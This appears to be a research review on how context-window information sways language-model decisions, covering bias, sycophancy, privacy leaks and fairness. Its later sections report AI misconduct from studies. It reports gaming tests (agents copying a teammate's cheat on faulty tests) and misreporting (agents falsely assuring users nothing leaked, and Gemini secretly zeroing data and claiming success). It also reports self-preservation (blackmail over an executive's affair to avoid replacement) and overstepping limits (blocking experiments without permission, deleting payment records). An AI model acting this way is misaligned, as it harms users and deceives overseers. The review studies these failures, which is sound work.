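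Models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, which is reasonable, but in both countries they did so less often than people buy them. A habit of always naming the most popular type of car would not explain this, because it would produce too few electric recommendations in Canada but too many in Norway, where most new cars are electric. The shortfall in both countries suggests a pull toward older habits or older training data.

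A counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ only in which plan they say is in force, could test the policy case more directly. Both prompts would state every disadvantage of switching, including having to undo what people have already built. If the models still favored the existing plan by a wide margin, its status would be influencing their judgment without being a reason to prefer it.

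## Can a model disregard what it has read when told to?

Telling a model to disregard part of its context window does not reliably produce the answer it would have given without that part. The instruction can reduce a model's average bias toward a group and still leave its individual answers far from what they would have been. Asking the question in a fresh context that never contained the information works much better, while asking the model whether the information influenced it works poorly.

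### Hindsight and inadmissible evidence

People also find it hard to disregard what they know. Once they learn how something turned out, they tend to think that outcome was more likely, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff found this bias in 1975, even when he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The finding is in some doubt, because FORRT's page on replications of the study, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures.

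Judges similarly tell jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence they have heard, and appeals courts accept this instruction as enough protection for the defendant. Yet jurors who have heard such evidence are more likely to convict than jurors who haven't, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*.

People can correct for what they know, at least on average. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who had learned an outcome initially put its probability at 58.9%. When the researchers then asked them for a foresight judgment, the figure fell to 49.2%, close to the study's average for all foresight judgments. Some people may still have corrected too much and others too little. It is hard to find out who, because someone who judged the case before learning the outcome may remember the earlier answer.

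With a language model the check is easy, because an experimenter can give one copy the information and withhold it from another.

### Instructions to ignore race and gender

Christian and Mazor ran this comparison on GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They started from 65 of Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, each posing a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. The original prompts often differed in more than race and gender. The prompts for a military recruiting scenario, for example, described 30-year-old Black, Asian and Hispanic men as "young" but white and Native American men of the same age as "not young". Christian and Mazor therefore rebuilt the scenarios from templates in which only race, gender and the matching grammar changed. Combining the 65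 scenarios with four races and two genders gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each scenario, which left out race and gender and called the person "they".

For each prompt, they measured the log-odds of "yes" and compared them with the same model's log-odds on the blinded version. The table gives the average distance between the two, ignoring direction:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 (logits) | Qwen2.5-7B (logits) |
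|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Judge only a redacted version in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction increased the distance, and asking the model to imagine not knowing the information increased it most. These distances are large. If the blinded model gave "yes" a probability of 50%, a distance of 3.85 would move that probability to 98% or 2%. But the distances don't show how many decisions changed, because a model that strongly favors "yes" can shift a lot and still answer "yes".

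### Less group bias, worse answers

The first three instructions partly reduced the bias for or against particular groups, although both models still favored Black people under all of them. A model can become less biased and still move further from its blinded answers. Suppose the blinded model gives a loan application log-odds of +1, a 73% chance of approval. With race in the prompt, it gives +1 to a white applicant and +2 to a Black one. After an instruction to ignore race, it gives +6 to both, a chance of over 99%. The gap between the groups has vanished, but the average distance from the blinded answer has grown from 0.5 to 5.

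When told to ignore race and gender, both models in the experiment leaned more toward "yes" than their blinded copies did. The models also sometimes overcorrected. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 logits without any instruction, but favored women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender.

In the more elaborate attempt shown in the last row of the table, the user asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and the researchers inserted a correct rewrite as the model's reply. The user then told the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge only the redacted text. The researchers found no significant group bias in either model after this. But the answers had also become more erratic, which makes a group difference harder to detect, so some bias may have remained.

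The most likely reason for the failure is that the original scenario was still in the context window, where the model could attend to it. However, the conversation also included a rewriting task and a request to imagine something. Neither was in the blinded prompt, and they could have changed the answers by themselves.

The same doubt applies to the whole table, because Christian and Mazor didn't measure how much harmless rewording alone changes the answers. Changing "he" to "they" also rewords the prompt, and Yang and colleagues found that a neutral paraphrase flipped medical answers about as often as a change of gender did. A good control would add "ignore race and gender" to the blinded prompts, which mention neither. If those answers also moved by several logits, the wording of the instruction would explain much of the damage. The cause matters less to a bank, because either way the instruction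 doesn't produce the decision a blinded model would have made.

### Disputes in which only "me" moves

The second half of the study largely avoids the wording problem. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, over things like an overhanging tree, a loan or a roommate's dishes, with an account from each party. Every prompt contained both accounts in full. Only their order and which one the user called "my side" changed. The model had to say whether it sided with "You" or "Them".

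Moving the label changed the log-odds of siding with the same party by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. In an otherwise balanced dispute, a change of 9.3 means GPT-4.1 would side with a roommate 99% of the time if that roommate was the user and 1% of the time if not. Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

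Instructions again worked poorly. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits whatever the researchers told it. GPT-4.1's bias fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits when they told it to ignore which party was the user or to answer as if it didn't know. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it instead favored the user's opponent by 5.9 logits.

One remaining alternative explanation is that the model has a habit of answering "You", which always stood for the user. Such a model would look sycophantic even if it had no preference between the parties. A prompt in which the user says "I am Person D" and asks the model to choose between D and Q would distinguish this habit from sycophancy. But even if the habit were the cause, the user would still get favorable verdicts they didn't deserve.

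### Asking a fresh copy

People can't consult a version of themselves that never heard the evidence, but a model can. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. In the race and gender scenarios, the models used it this often:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Do not discriminate | 0% | 1% |
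| Ignore race and gender | 24% | 30% |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 35% | 8% |

The models hardly ever blinded themselves unless the instruction suggested it, and usually not even then. Their redactions were also imperfect. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either one in its messages to the copy, but 33% of those messages contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model described the case but left out the question. In the disputes, Qwen almost never used the tool. GPT-4.1 used it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, but often gave the copy too little information.

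To find out whether the method would work if the models used it properly, the researchers wrote the calls themselves, with correct redactions, and showed each model the copy's "yes" or "no". They then calculated the final chance of a "yes" as

b × y + (1 − b) × n,

where b is the chance that the blinded copy says "yes", y is the chance that the model says "yes" after the copy has done so, and n is the chance that it says "yes" after the copy has said "no". If b is 70%, y is 95% and n is 10%, the result is 69.5%, almost exactly the blinded answer. The real models deferred to their copies often enough that their answers ended up closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction at all, and no significant group bias remained.

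In the disputes, the models deferred to their copies less often. GPT-4.1 followed its copy in 79% of cases, but more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than when it hadn't (76%). For Qwen, the paper reports 94% and 89%, but an overall rate of 85%. An overall rate can't be lower than both of its parts, so at least one of those figures is wrong or covers different cases. The models remained significantly sycophantic, though much less so than with instructions alone.

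Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they overruled a blinded copy's answer that they had seen. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. This difference is good evidence of bias, since each party was the user equally often and the merits of the disputes can't explain it. But the bias need not have been knowing. The same percentages would result if the copy's answer shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds by 1.37 toward the side it named and the label "me" still added 0.22 in the user's favor. A small remaining effect of the label could therefore produce the difference without any decision to flatter.

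The model can be right to overrule the copy, because the blinded answer shows what the model would have said without the information, and that can be wrong. The blinded answer may also rely on proxies for the information that remain after redaction. The method is useful in practice because the operator can read the message to the copy and its reply, and can see when the model overruled it. An operator who doesn't want the model to be able to overrule the copy can use the blinded answer directly.

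### Have newer models learned to do it?

Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and in the main tests both had to answer in one word, without a chance to reason first. A test from November 2026 found more favorable results for current models. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) repeated the hindsight experiment with GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models read 90 short everyday situations and estimated how likely a certain result was. In separate calls, Jhang told them that the result had happened and asked them to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.

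In all three models, the second set of estimates was slightly lower than the first, whereas hindsight bias would have raised it. The difference was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The instruction seems to have contributed, since removing it raised Claude's estimates by 3.9 points. The models may therefore have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause. The situations also come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training.

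This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Jhang averaged the shifts with their signs, so opposite errors could have cancelled out. GPT-4.1 also looked much better on average group bias than on its distance from the blinded answers. The newer models might do well on both measures, but we can't tell without measuring their distance from the blinded answers too.

Jhang also had models estimate quantities after giving them a number that the prompt attributed to an unrelated random-number generator. On a scale from 0 (the number had no effect on the estimates) to 1 (the estimates moved fully in proportion to it), the small Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b only 0.04. GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low, though GPT-6.1 could already give many of the true answers, which makes a random number easy to ignore. When the prompt said that an existing arrangement had been assigned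 at random and could be changed without penalty, Jhang found no confirmed preference for keeping it. This suggests that models in the Waterloo study favored existing plans partly because there are usually reasons to keep such plans.

In other studies, telling models to ignore an influence has worked poorly. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried several prompts to stop LLM judges from being swayed by earlier scores, and found none they could recommend for general use. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), the wording of a tool's description changed models' ratings of how aversive a task was. Telling Gemini and Grok to treat the wording as cosmetic did not remove the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 responded to the same instruction by not using the tool at all.

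Models also have difficulty disregarding knowledge from training. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events that had already happened, using only what people knew before January 2023. They compared these forecasts with forecasts of events after the models' training data ended, whose outcomes the models could not have known. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in accuracy.

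Later events might be harder to forecast, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions about late 2024. The training data of DeepSeek-V3.2 covered that period, while GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, although the two did about equally well on events that neither could have known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. This evidence bears only indirectly on the context window, because an operator can't delete a fact from a trained model the way they can delete a sentence from a prompt. It does show that a model's reasoning can leave out later events without proving that the model disregarded them. When the reasoning models had to think step by step, nearly 99% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet they had a larger remaining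 gap than the other models.

### Do models report what influenced them?

Operators could at least catch failures if a model's explanations reliably showed when a forbidden fact had affected its answer, but early models' explanations did not. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correct option had the same letter in every example question in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for a new question even when it was wrong, and their detailed justifications never mentioned the pattern.

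*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in hiring, lending and university admissions. A language model read 30 files per task and proposed details that might affect the decision. Other models then wrote pairs of files that differed in one such detail, and seven models judged the files and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers flagged a detail if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

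The effects were about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every flagged gender effect favored women, and every flagged effect of race or ethnicity favored minorities. Both Gemma models also favored loan applications written in formal language. In one pair of applications, a single sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The stated reason in one version was that the applicant's debts were too high, and in the other that good credit outweighed them. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

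That last figure may understate how often the model disclosed religion's influence when it occurred. The size and significance of the effect imply roughly 350 flips, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance and rewording produced equal numbers in each direction, religion caused only about 90 of them. A model that mentioned the influence every time would then cite religion in about 26% of the flips, still below the 30% threshold. Claude cited it in 12.4%, so it probably left out some real influences, but far fewer than seven in eight.

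Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions Grok also called such factors irrelevant, and the researchers counted a dismissal as a mention. A model can pass the test by naming a factor and denying that it matters, even if the factor changes the decision.

The source of the information also affects whether models acknowledge it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as their politics, before a question such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call's result. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

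When an answer matched the preference, every model was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the evidence came from a tool or was raw material. This is worrying for agents, which get much of their information that way. However, only 43% to 58% of the answers followed the preference, and each question had two sides, so some of the matches may have been coincidences with no tailoring to record. Telling the models to credit their sources narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models, but in four of them this was mainly because unacknowledged tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message.

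Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, showed models their own responses and asked whether removing a cue from the prompt would have changed the answer. The cues included a user's opinion about a personal conflict and a note that a Stanford professor favored option B. The researchers first ran each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it to find cases where the cue had clearly changed the answer and cases where it had made little difference.

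When asked whether a cue had changed its answer, Qwen3.5-397B never answered yes for user opinions that had done so, and answered yes for only 19% of the other influential cues. The smaller Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not the cue had mattered, so its answers were just as uninformative. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the larger model's responses, identified 32% of the influential opinions and 62% of the other influential cues, with false alarms in only 3% of the cases where the cue had not changed the answer.

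Training on the results of thousands of similar experiments raised Qwen3.5-397B's detection rates to 11% and 45%, still below the outsider's. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so there was no sign that a model has special access to what caused its answers.

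## Is exposure to information a hazard even when nothing is disclosed?

Information in the context window can do harm even if the model never reveals it, because it can change what the model decides or does. Researchers have mostly studied the risk that the model reveals a secret.

### Why privacy tests look at what comes out

An agent that handles someone's email, calendar and medical records reads a lot of private information. The usual view is that this creates a risk, and that the harm comes when the agent discloses something. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes unneeded information as "one careless action or one attack away from an outright leak". In its example, an agent that needs one of a patient's vital signs also fetches the patient's national ID number and home address. The paper mentions that such details can also bias the agent's later reasoning, but its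 experiments test only whether the agent acquires and reveals them.

Most of these tests rest on the theory of contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. The theory holds that privacy means information flows only as the norms of its setting allow, which is different from secrecy. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's depression but may not tell the patient's employer. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and under what conditions the sender may share it.

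Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested this on 15 agents. In each of 117 scenarios, the agent had a workspace with messages, lists and a calendar, and received a request such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies. The reply had to include some items from the workspace and leave out others, such as personal shopping. On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios, ranging from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are high partly because the researchers searched for scenarios that make agents leak. Every agent saw every forbidden item, but the leakage score counted only whether one appeared in the output.

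*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also measured exposure. Five models carried out 389 tasks using working email, chat and calendar services that the researchers had filled with invented records. Of the 1,175 private items listed for these tasks, 79.2% reached the agent's context window. The agents revealed at least one such item in 46.8% of tasks, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one counts items and the other counts tasks. The researchers then added a second model that checked outgoing messages and could block private details or make them vaguer. The share of tasks with a leak, the usual measure of safety, fell to 17.8%, but 74.2% of the items still reached the context window, almost as many as before.

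Some of that exposure may have been hard to avoid, because a single message can contain both what the agent needs and what it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues instead tested agents on 1,182 cases where they could complete the task without fetching any unneeded private data. Llama-3.2-3B fetched such data anyway in 7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%, with the other eight models in between. Models that completed more tasks also tended to fetch unneeded data more often. GPT-5.1 was an exception, completing almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but fetching unneeded data in only 21% of cases.

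### When a fact changes the decision

Suppose a hiring agent comes across an old email that mentions an applicant's depression, and rejects the applicant because of it. The agent tells no one about the email, so a test for leaks would find nothing wrong, but the applicant has still been denied a job because of information the agent should not have considered.

Three things can happen to a fact like this. Exposure means only that it is in the context window. Influence means that it changes how likely the agent is to take some action. Disclosure means that someone who shouldn't have the information receives it. Influence can be written as

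P(A = a | S = s, X = x) ≠ P(A = a | S = s′, X = x),

where A is the agent's action, S is the fact and X is everything else in the context window. The fact has influence if changing it from s to s′, with the rest held fixed, changes the probability of some action a. One of the two values can be "absent", and the formula then compares an agent that has read the email with one that hasn't. A counterfactual pair tests exactly this, given enough runs to tell the difference from the noise floor.

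Exposure to information doesn't always change what an agent does. An agent that reads a patient's ID number while copying out a temperature will probably copy the same temperature it would have without seeing the number. An agent can also disclose a fact that didn't affect its decision, for example by mentioning the depression in a rejection letter it would have sent anyway.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents a theory of privacy based on how information influences decisions. Its main example is the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to predict who was pregnant and then marketed baby products to them. Limits on who may receive information don't easily prevent this, because Target had obtained the purchase history legitimately and inferred the pregnancies from it. The paper instead requires a system to "simulate ignorance"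 of a protected fact, so that neither the fact nor a proxy for it affects the decision. It contrasts this with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn from the inclusion of one person's data. A system can meet that standard and still base its decision about a customer on her pregnancy.

The formula finds an influence but doesn't show whether it is wrong. An allergy should change a prescription, and a borrower's income should change a loan decision even if it correlates with their health. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge which influences are wrong.

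The two theories can disagree about information that has no effect on the agent's output. Nissenbaum requires the gathering of information to fit its setting too, so a medical email in a hiring agent's context window may already be a violation. Datta and colleagues count it as a violation only when the agent uses the email.

### Who could notice

Influence and leakage are more closely related than the hiring example suggests. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proved that information flows from a secret input to a system's visible outputs if and only if the secret causally affects those outputs when the other inputs are held fixed. Anyone who watches enough of the system's decisions under those conditions can therefore learn something about the secret.

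One decision may reveal very little, however. Suppose the hiring agent gives an interview to 80% of applicants with no medical email and to 70% of otherwise identical applicants who have one, and that one applicant in ten has one. An outsider who sees a single rejection should raise the probability that this applicant has such an email from 10% to

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 14%.

This would be a minor leak, but about 100 of every 1,000 applicants with such an email lose an interview because of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this ten-percentage-point gap, an auditor would need about 300 decisions from each group, or about 26,000 if the gap were one point. Each applicant sees only one decision, which makes the harm hard for them to notice.

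Even someone who sees thousands of decisions can miss the influence if other inputs vary. In another example from Datta and colleagues, a retailer hides its use of pregnancy status by also sending baby-product offers to customers who aren't pregnant and are unlikely to look at the offers. Pregnant and non-pregnant customers may then receive the offers equally often. The influence appears only in a comparison of customers who are equally likely to look at the offers.

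An influence can also disclose information when a person acts on it. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a browsing profile meant to look like a gay man's received many more ads for nursing schools. The ads had no obvious connection to sexual orientation, so a user who responded to one could reveal his orientation to the school without realising it.

### A choice that gives the secret away

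Agents that browse the web can reveal a secret in much the same way, by choosing an option that fits what they know about the user. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 9,760 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In 7,630 sessions, the agent first completed a task on a website that showed a private fact about the user. For example, it checked the user's role on a trade union's membership list. It then went to a second website to register the user for a community event, where it could register them through one of several organisations, including the union, or through none. Every option completed the task, and the user had told the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details."

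The agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of these sessions, and an option that revealed nothing in 31.2%. In the control sessions, agents went straight to the second website without learning the secret, and chose an option that revealed nothing 87.2% of the time. The researchers also varied the secret and shuffled the options. Agents chose a given option 61.1% of the time when it matched the secret, but only 1.2% when the secret was a different one, so a preference for certain options or positions can't explain the result.

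At these average rates, one click is enough to disclose a secret. If there are four equally likely secrets, a website that sees the agent choose one of the matching options can be about 94% sure that it has found the right one, because

0.611 / (0.611 + 3 × 0.012) = 0.94.

In many of their statements, the agents treated using a secret as different from sharing it. In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent noted before reaching the second website that it must not share the information, but it revealed the information anyway in 56.7% of those sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 opened the help guide for the user's subscription plan, and the website's log recorded which guide it was, but the model then explained that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide to open".

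Some secrets influenced the agents' choices much more than others. Compared with the control sessions, the agents chose the option naming the user's bank only 2.6 percentage points more often, and the one naming the user's health provider only 2.8 points more often. For facts such as occupation, subscription plan and ownership of a document, the average increase was 83 points.

The increase was larger when the first task required the secret (70.7 points) than when the secret was merely on the page (32.0 points). Note-taking may explain much of this difference, since agents wrote the secret into their notes in 93.3% of sessions when the task required it and 25.5% when it didn't. Once the secret was in the notes, the leak rates were similar (81.3% and 84.8%).

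The websites were simple and invented, and the agents kept their full history, which some real products shorten or delete between tasks. The experiment measures a failure to follow the privacy instruction. Without that instruction, choosing the matching option would often be helpful, so the results don't show that agents should never adapt to what they know.

### A teammate's cheat

An agent's context window can also contain other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether seeing a teammate cheat makes an agent cheat. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

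In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap could arise because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would make both the first cheat and later ones more likely. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. The share of agents that cheated was as follows:

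| Model | No accepted cheat in the record (%) | One accepted cheat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An accepted cheat shows an agent how to cheat and suggests that cheating is tolerated. The suggestion alone increased cheating. When lone agents had no cheat to copy but read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. That sentence may not count as irrelevant, since it describes how the operator grades the work, though it doesn't cancel the rule against cheating.

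The method also seems to have an effect without the sign. When the record contained a cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when the record was empty. The two figures come from different experiments.

Vaid concludes that rejecting a cheat offers little protection, citing an experiment in which an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. This is weak evidence because the experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. In an earlier experiment, 33% of agents with an empty record cheated when they knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Better evidence comes from the planted records, where adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

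The effect carried over to new problems within the same conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared with the old context window.

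Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other work.

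### Emails about an affair

The best-known case of incidental information leading to misconduct comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Sixteen models each acted as an email agent at a fictional company. Each model read in the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. The model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

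None of the models blackmailed anyone when the emails mentioned the affair but there was no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals. Adding only the threat of replacement led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail in 86% of runs, but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. Tests that change one item at a time can therefore miss the risk. A counterfactual pair that added or removed the affair with neither motive present would have shown no effect, and might have suggested that an agent could safely read such emails.

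Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail appeared to be the only way for the model to protect its goals, and adjusted the prompts until its own models misbehaved. At the time, the company knew of no such behavior in real use. A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so telling a model to disregard something again worked only partly.

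Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in it. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), an outside study of 22 models from nine developers, also found that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have substantially reduced such behavior in their latest models. But good results on this test may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet Anthropic found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

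*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a new scenario in which the model was a research agent at an AI company. The model read old chat messages showing that a project leader had overruled its objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the data needed for the experiment with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, and only once, but many blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. These rates don't predict how often agents would do this in real workplaces, because the researchers were looking for failures and Gemini mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

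### Is this misalignment or just unreliability?

A sceptic could accept all these results but deny that they have much to do with alignment. A model that adds two numbers wrongly after reading nonsense has made a mistake, but the mistake doesn't suggest that the model has aims of its own. Lynch and colleagues similarly distinguish ordinary mistakes from cases in which the model understands that it is acting against the operator and pursues its own goal anyway.

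Most of the effects in this report are mistakes. The browsing agents' disclosures probably are too, because many of the agents seem not to have recognised that a choice can reveal a fact. In 839 of the 840 sessions where an agent wrote down the secret and then chose an option that revealed nothing, its reasoning cited the privacy instruction. The cheating agents are harder to classify, because they broke a rule they had been given but often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to think cheating was allowed. The blackmail cases fit the sceptic's description worst, since several models wrote that the act was unethical and then did it. These cases don't look like mistakes, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acted.

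The objection therefore describes most of the evidence correctly, but the hazard remains. A rejected applicant is just as badly off if the agent meant no harm. Developers also can't rely on tests in a clean context window if a model rarely cheats in those tests but cheats most of the time after reading a teammate's code.

### Do the best models resist?

Some current models resist some of these influences almost completely. Recent audits found that changing an applicant's name had little effect on hiring decisions on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had 84 chances to copy an accepted cheat and followed the rule every time. That result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%, which is still far below GPT-4.1's 86%.

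However, the six models in the browsing experiment all revealed the secret often, at rates from 56.6% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 69.9% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of the sessions that had one. The ranking of models can also change between similar tests. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Good results can therefore justify trusting a particular model with a particular kind of information, but they don't show that exposure in general has become harmless.

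### When reading more makes an agent safer

Withholding information can also make an agent more dangerous. In Vaid's experiments, when the record contained an unlabeled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule, and 18 of 84 cheated with it. Reading less doesn't reliably prevent leaks either. Of the five models Wang and Zhang tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash was exposed to the fewest private items (62.4%), but it leaked in 40.3% of tasks, compared with 33.4% for GPT-5.4. Wang and Zhang suggest that a model may read little because it explores poorly, not because it handles information well.

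These results count against any general rule that less context is safer, but not against keeping out information that a task clearly doesn't need, such as a home address when the task is to report a temperature. It is difficult, though, to know in advance what an agent will need.

In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failed company asked an agent to tell investors that $180,000 was left to share among them. The company's files contained a record of a $35,000 payment to the founder and an instruction from the company's lawyer not to send the notice until she had approved the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send the notice. In another, it sent the notice and later removed the payment from the records at the founder's request. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors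 even though the founder had told it to take no further action. The agent didn't always behave well with access to the files, but without them it would have had little chance of recognising the fraud. A filter that admitted only what the founder's request seemed to require would have included the investors' addresses and the email template but excluded the record of the payment.

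## Does hiding personal details make decisions fairer?

Hiding a personal detail stops it from directly affecting a decision, while an instruction to ignore it often doesn't. But the decision isn't always fairer, because the rest of the file may reveal the detail anyway, and some facts can't be interpreted correctly without it. In several experiments, hiding names also removed an advantage for women or minorities.

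### Deciding without the protected attribute

Computer scientists call this approach fairness through unawareness. The decision-maker may use everything in the file except a protected attribute, such as race or sex. If A is that attribute and X is the rest of the file, then

decision = f(X).

Two applicants with the same X therefore get the same decision whatever their A, apart from sampling noise.

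This guarantee covers only applicants whose files are otherwise identical, and files often differ between groups. A women's college or volunteer work at a mosque can act as a proxy for gender or religion, and the formula allows f to use it. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that a detail in X may mean different things for different groups.

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications with a two-year career gap, half of them from mothers. Most of the mothers were looking after children during the gap, and 10 of the 100 are unsuitable for the job. Of the other 100 applicants, 40 are unsuitable. The employer rejects any applicant with more than a 20% risk of being unsuitable.

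| Judge | Estimated risk, mothers | Estimated risk, others | Accepted | Suitable people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 25% | 25% | Nobody | 150 |
| Informed | 10% | 40% | The 100 mothers | 60 |

The blinded judge treats everyone alike and turns away 90 suitable mothers, but this outcome depends on who else applies. If mothers make up a share m of the applicants with a gap, the judge estimates the risk at 0.4 − 0.3m, which falls to 20% when m reaches two thirds. Above that share, the judge accepts everyone, including the applicants with a 40% risk.

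The informed judge makes better predictions but rejects 60 suitable people because of the group they belong to. The law may also forbid an employer to consider motherhood at all. Asking every applicant to complete a work sample would avoid this dilemma, because the employer would no longer need the gap as a clue.

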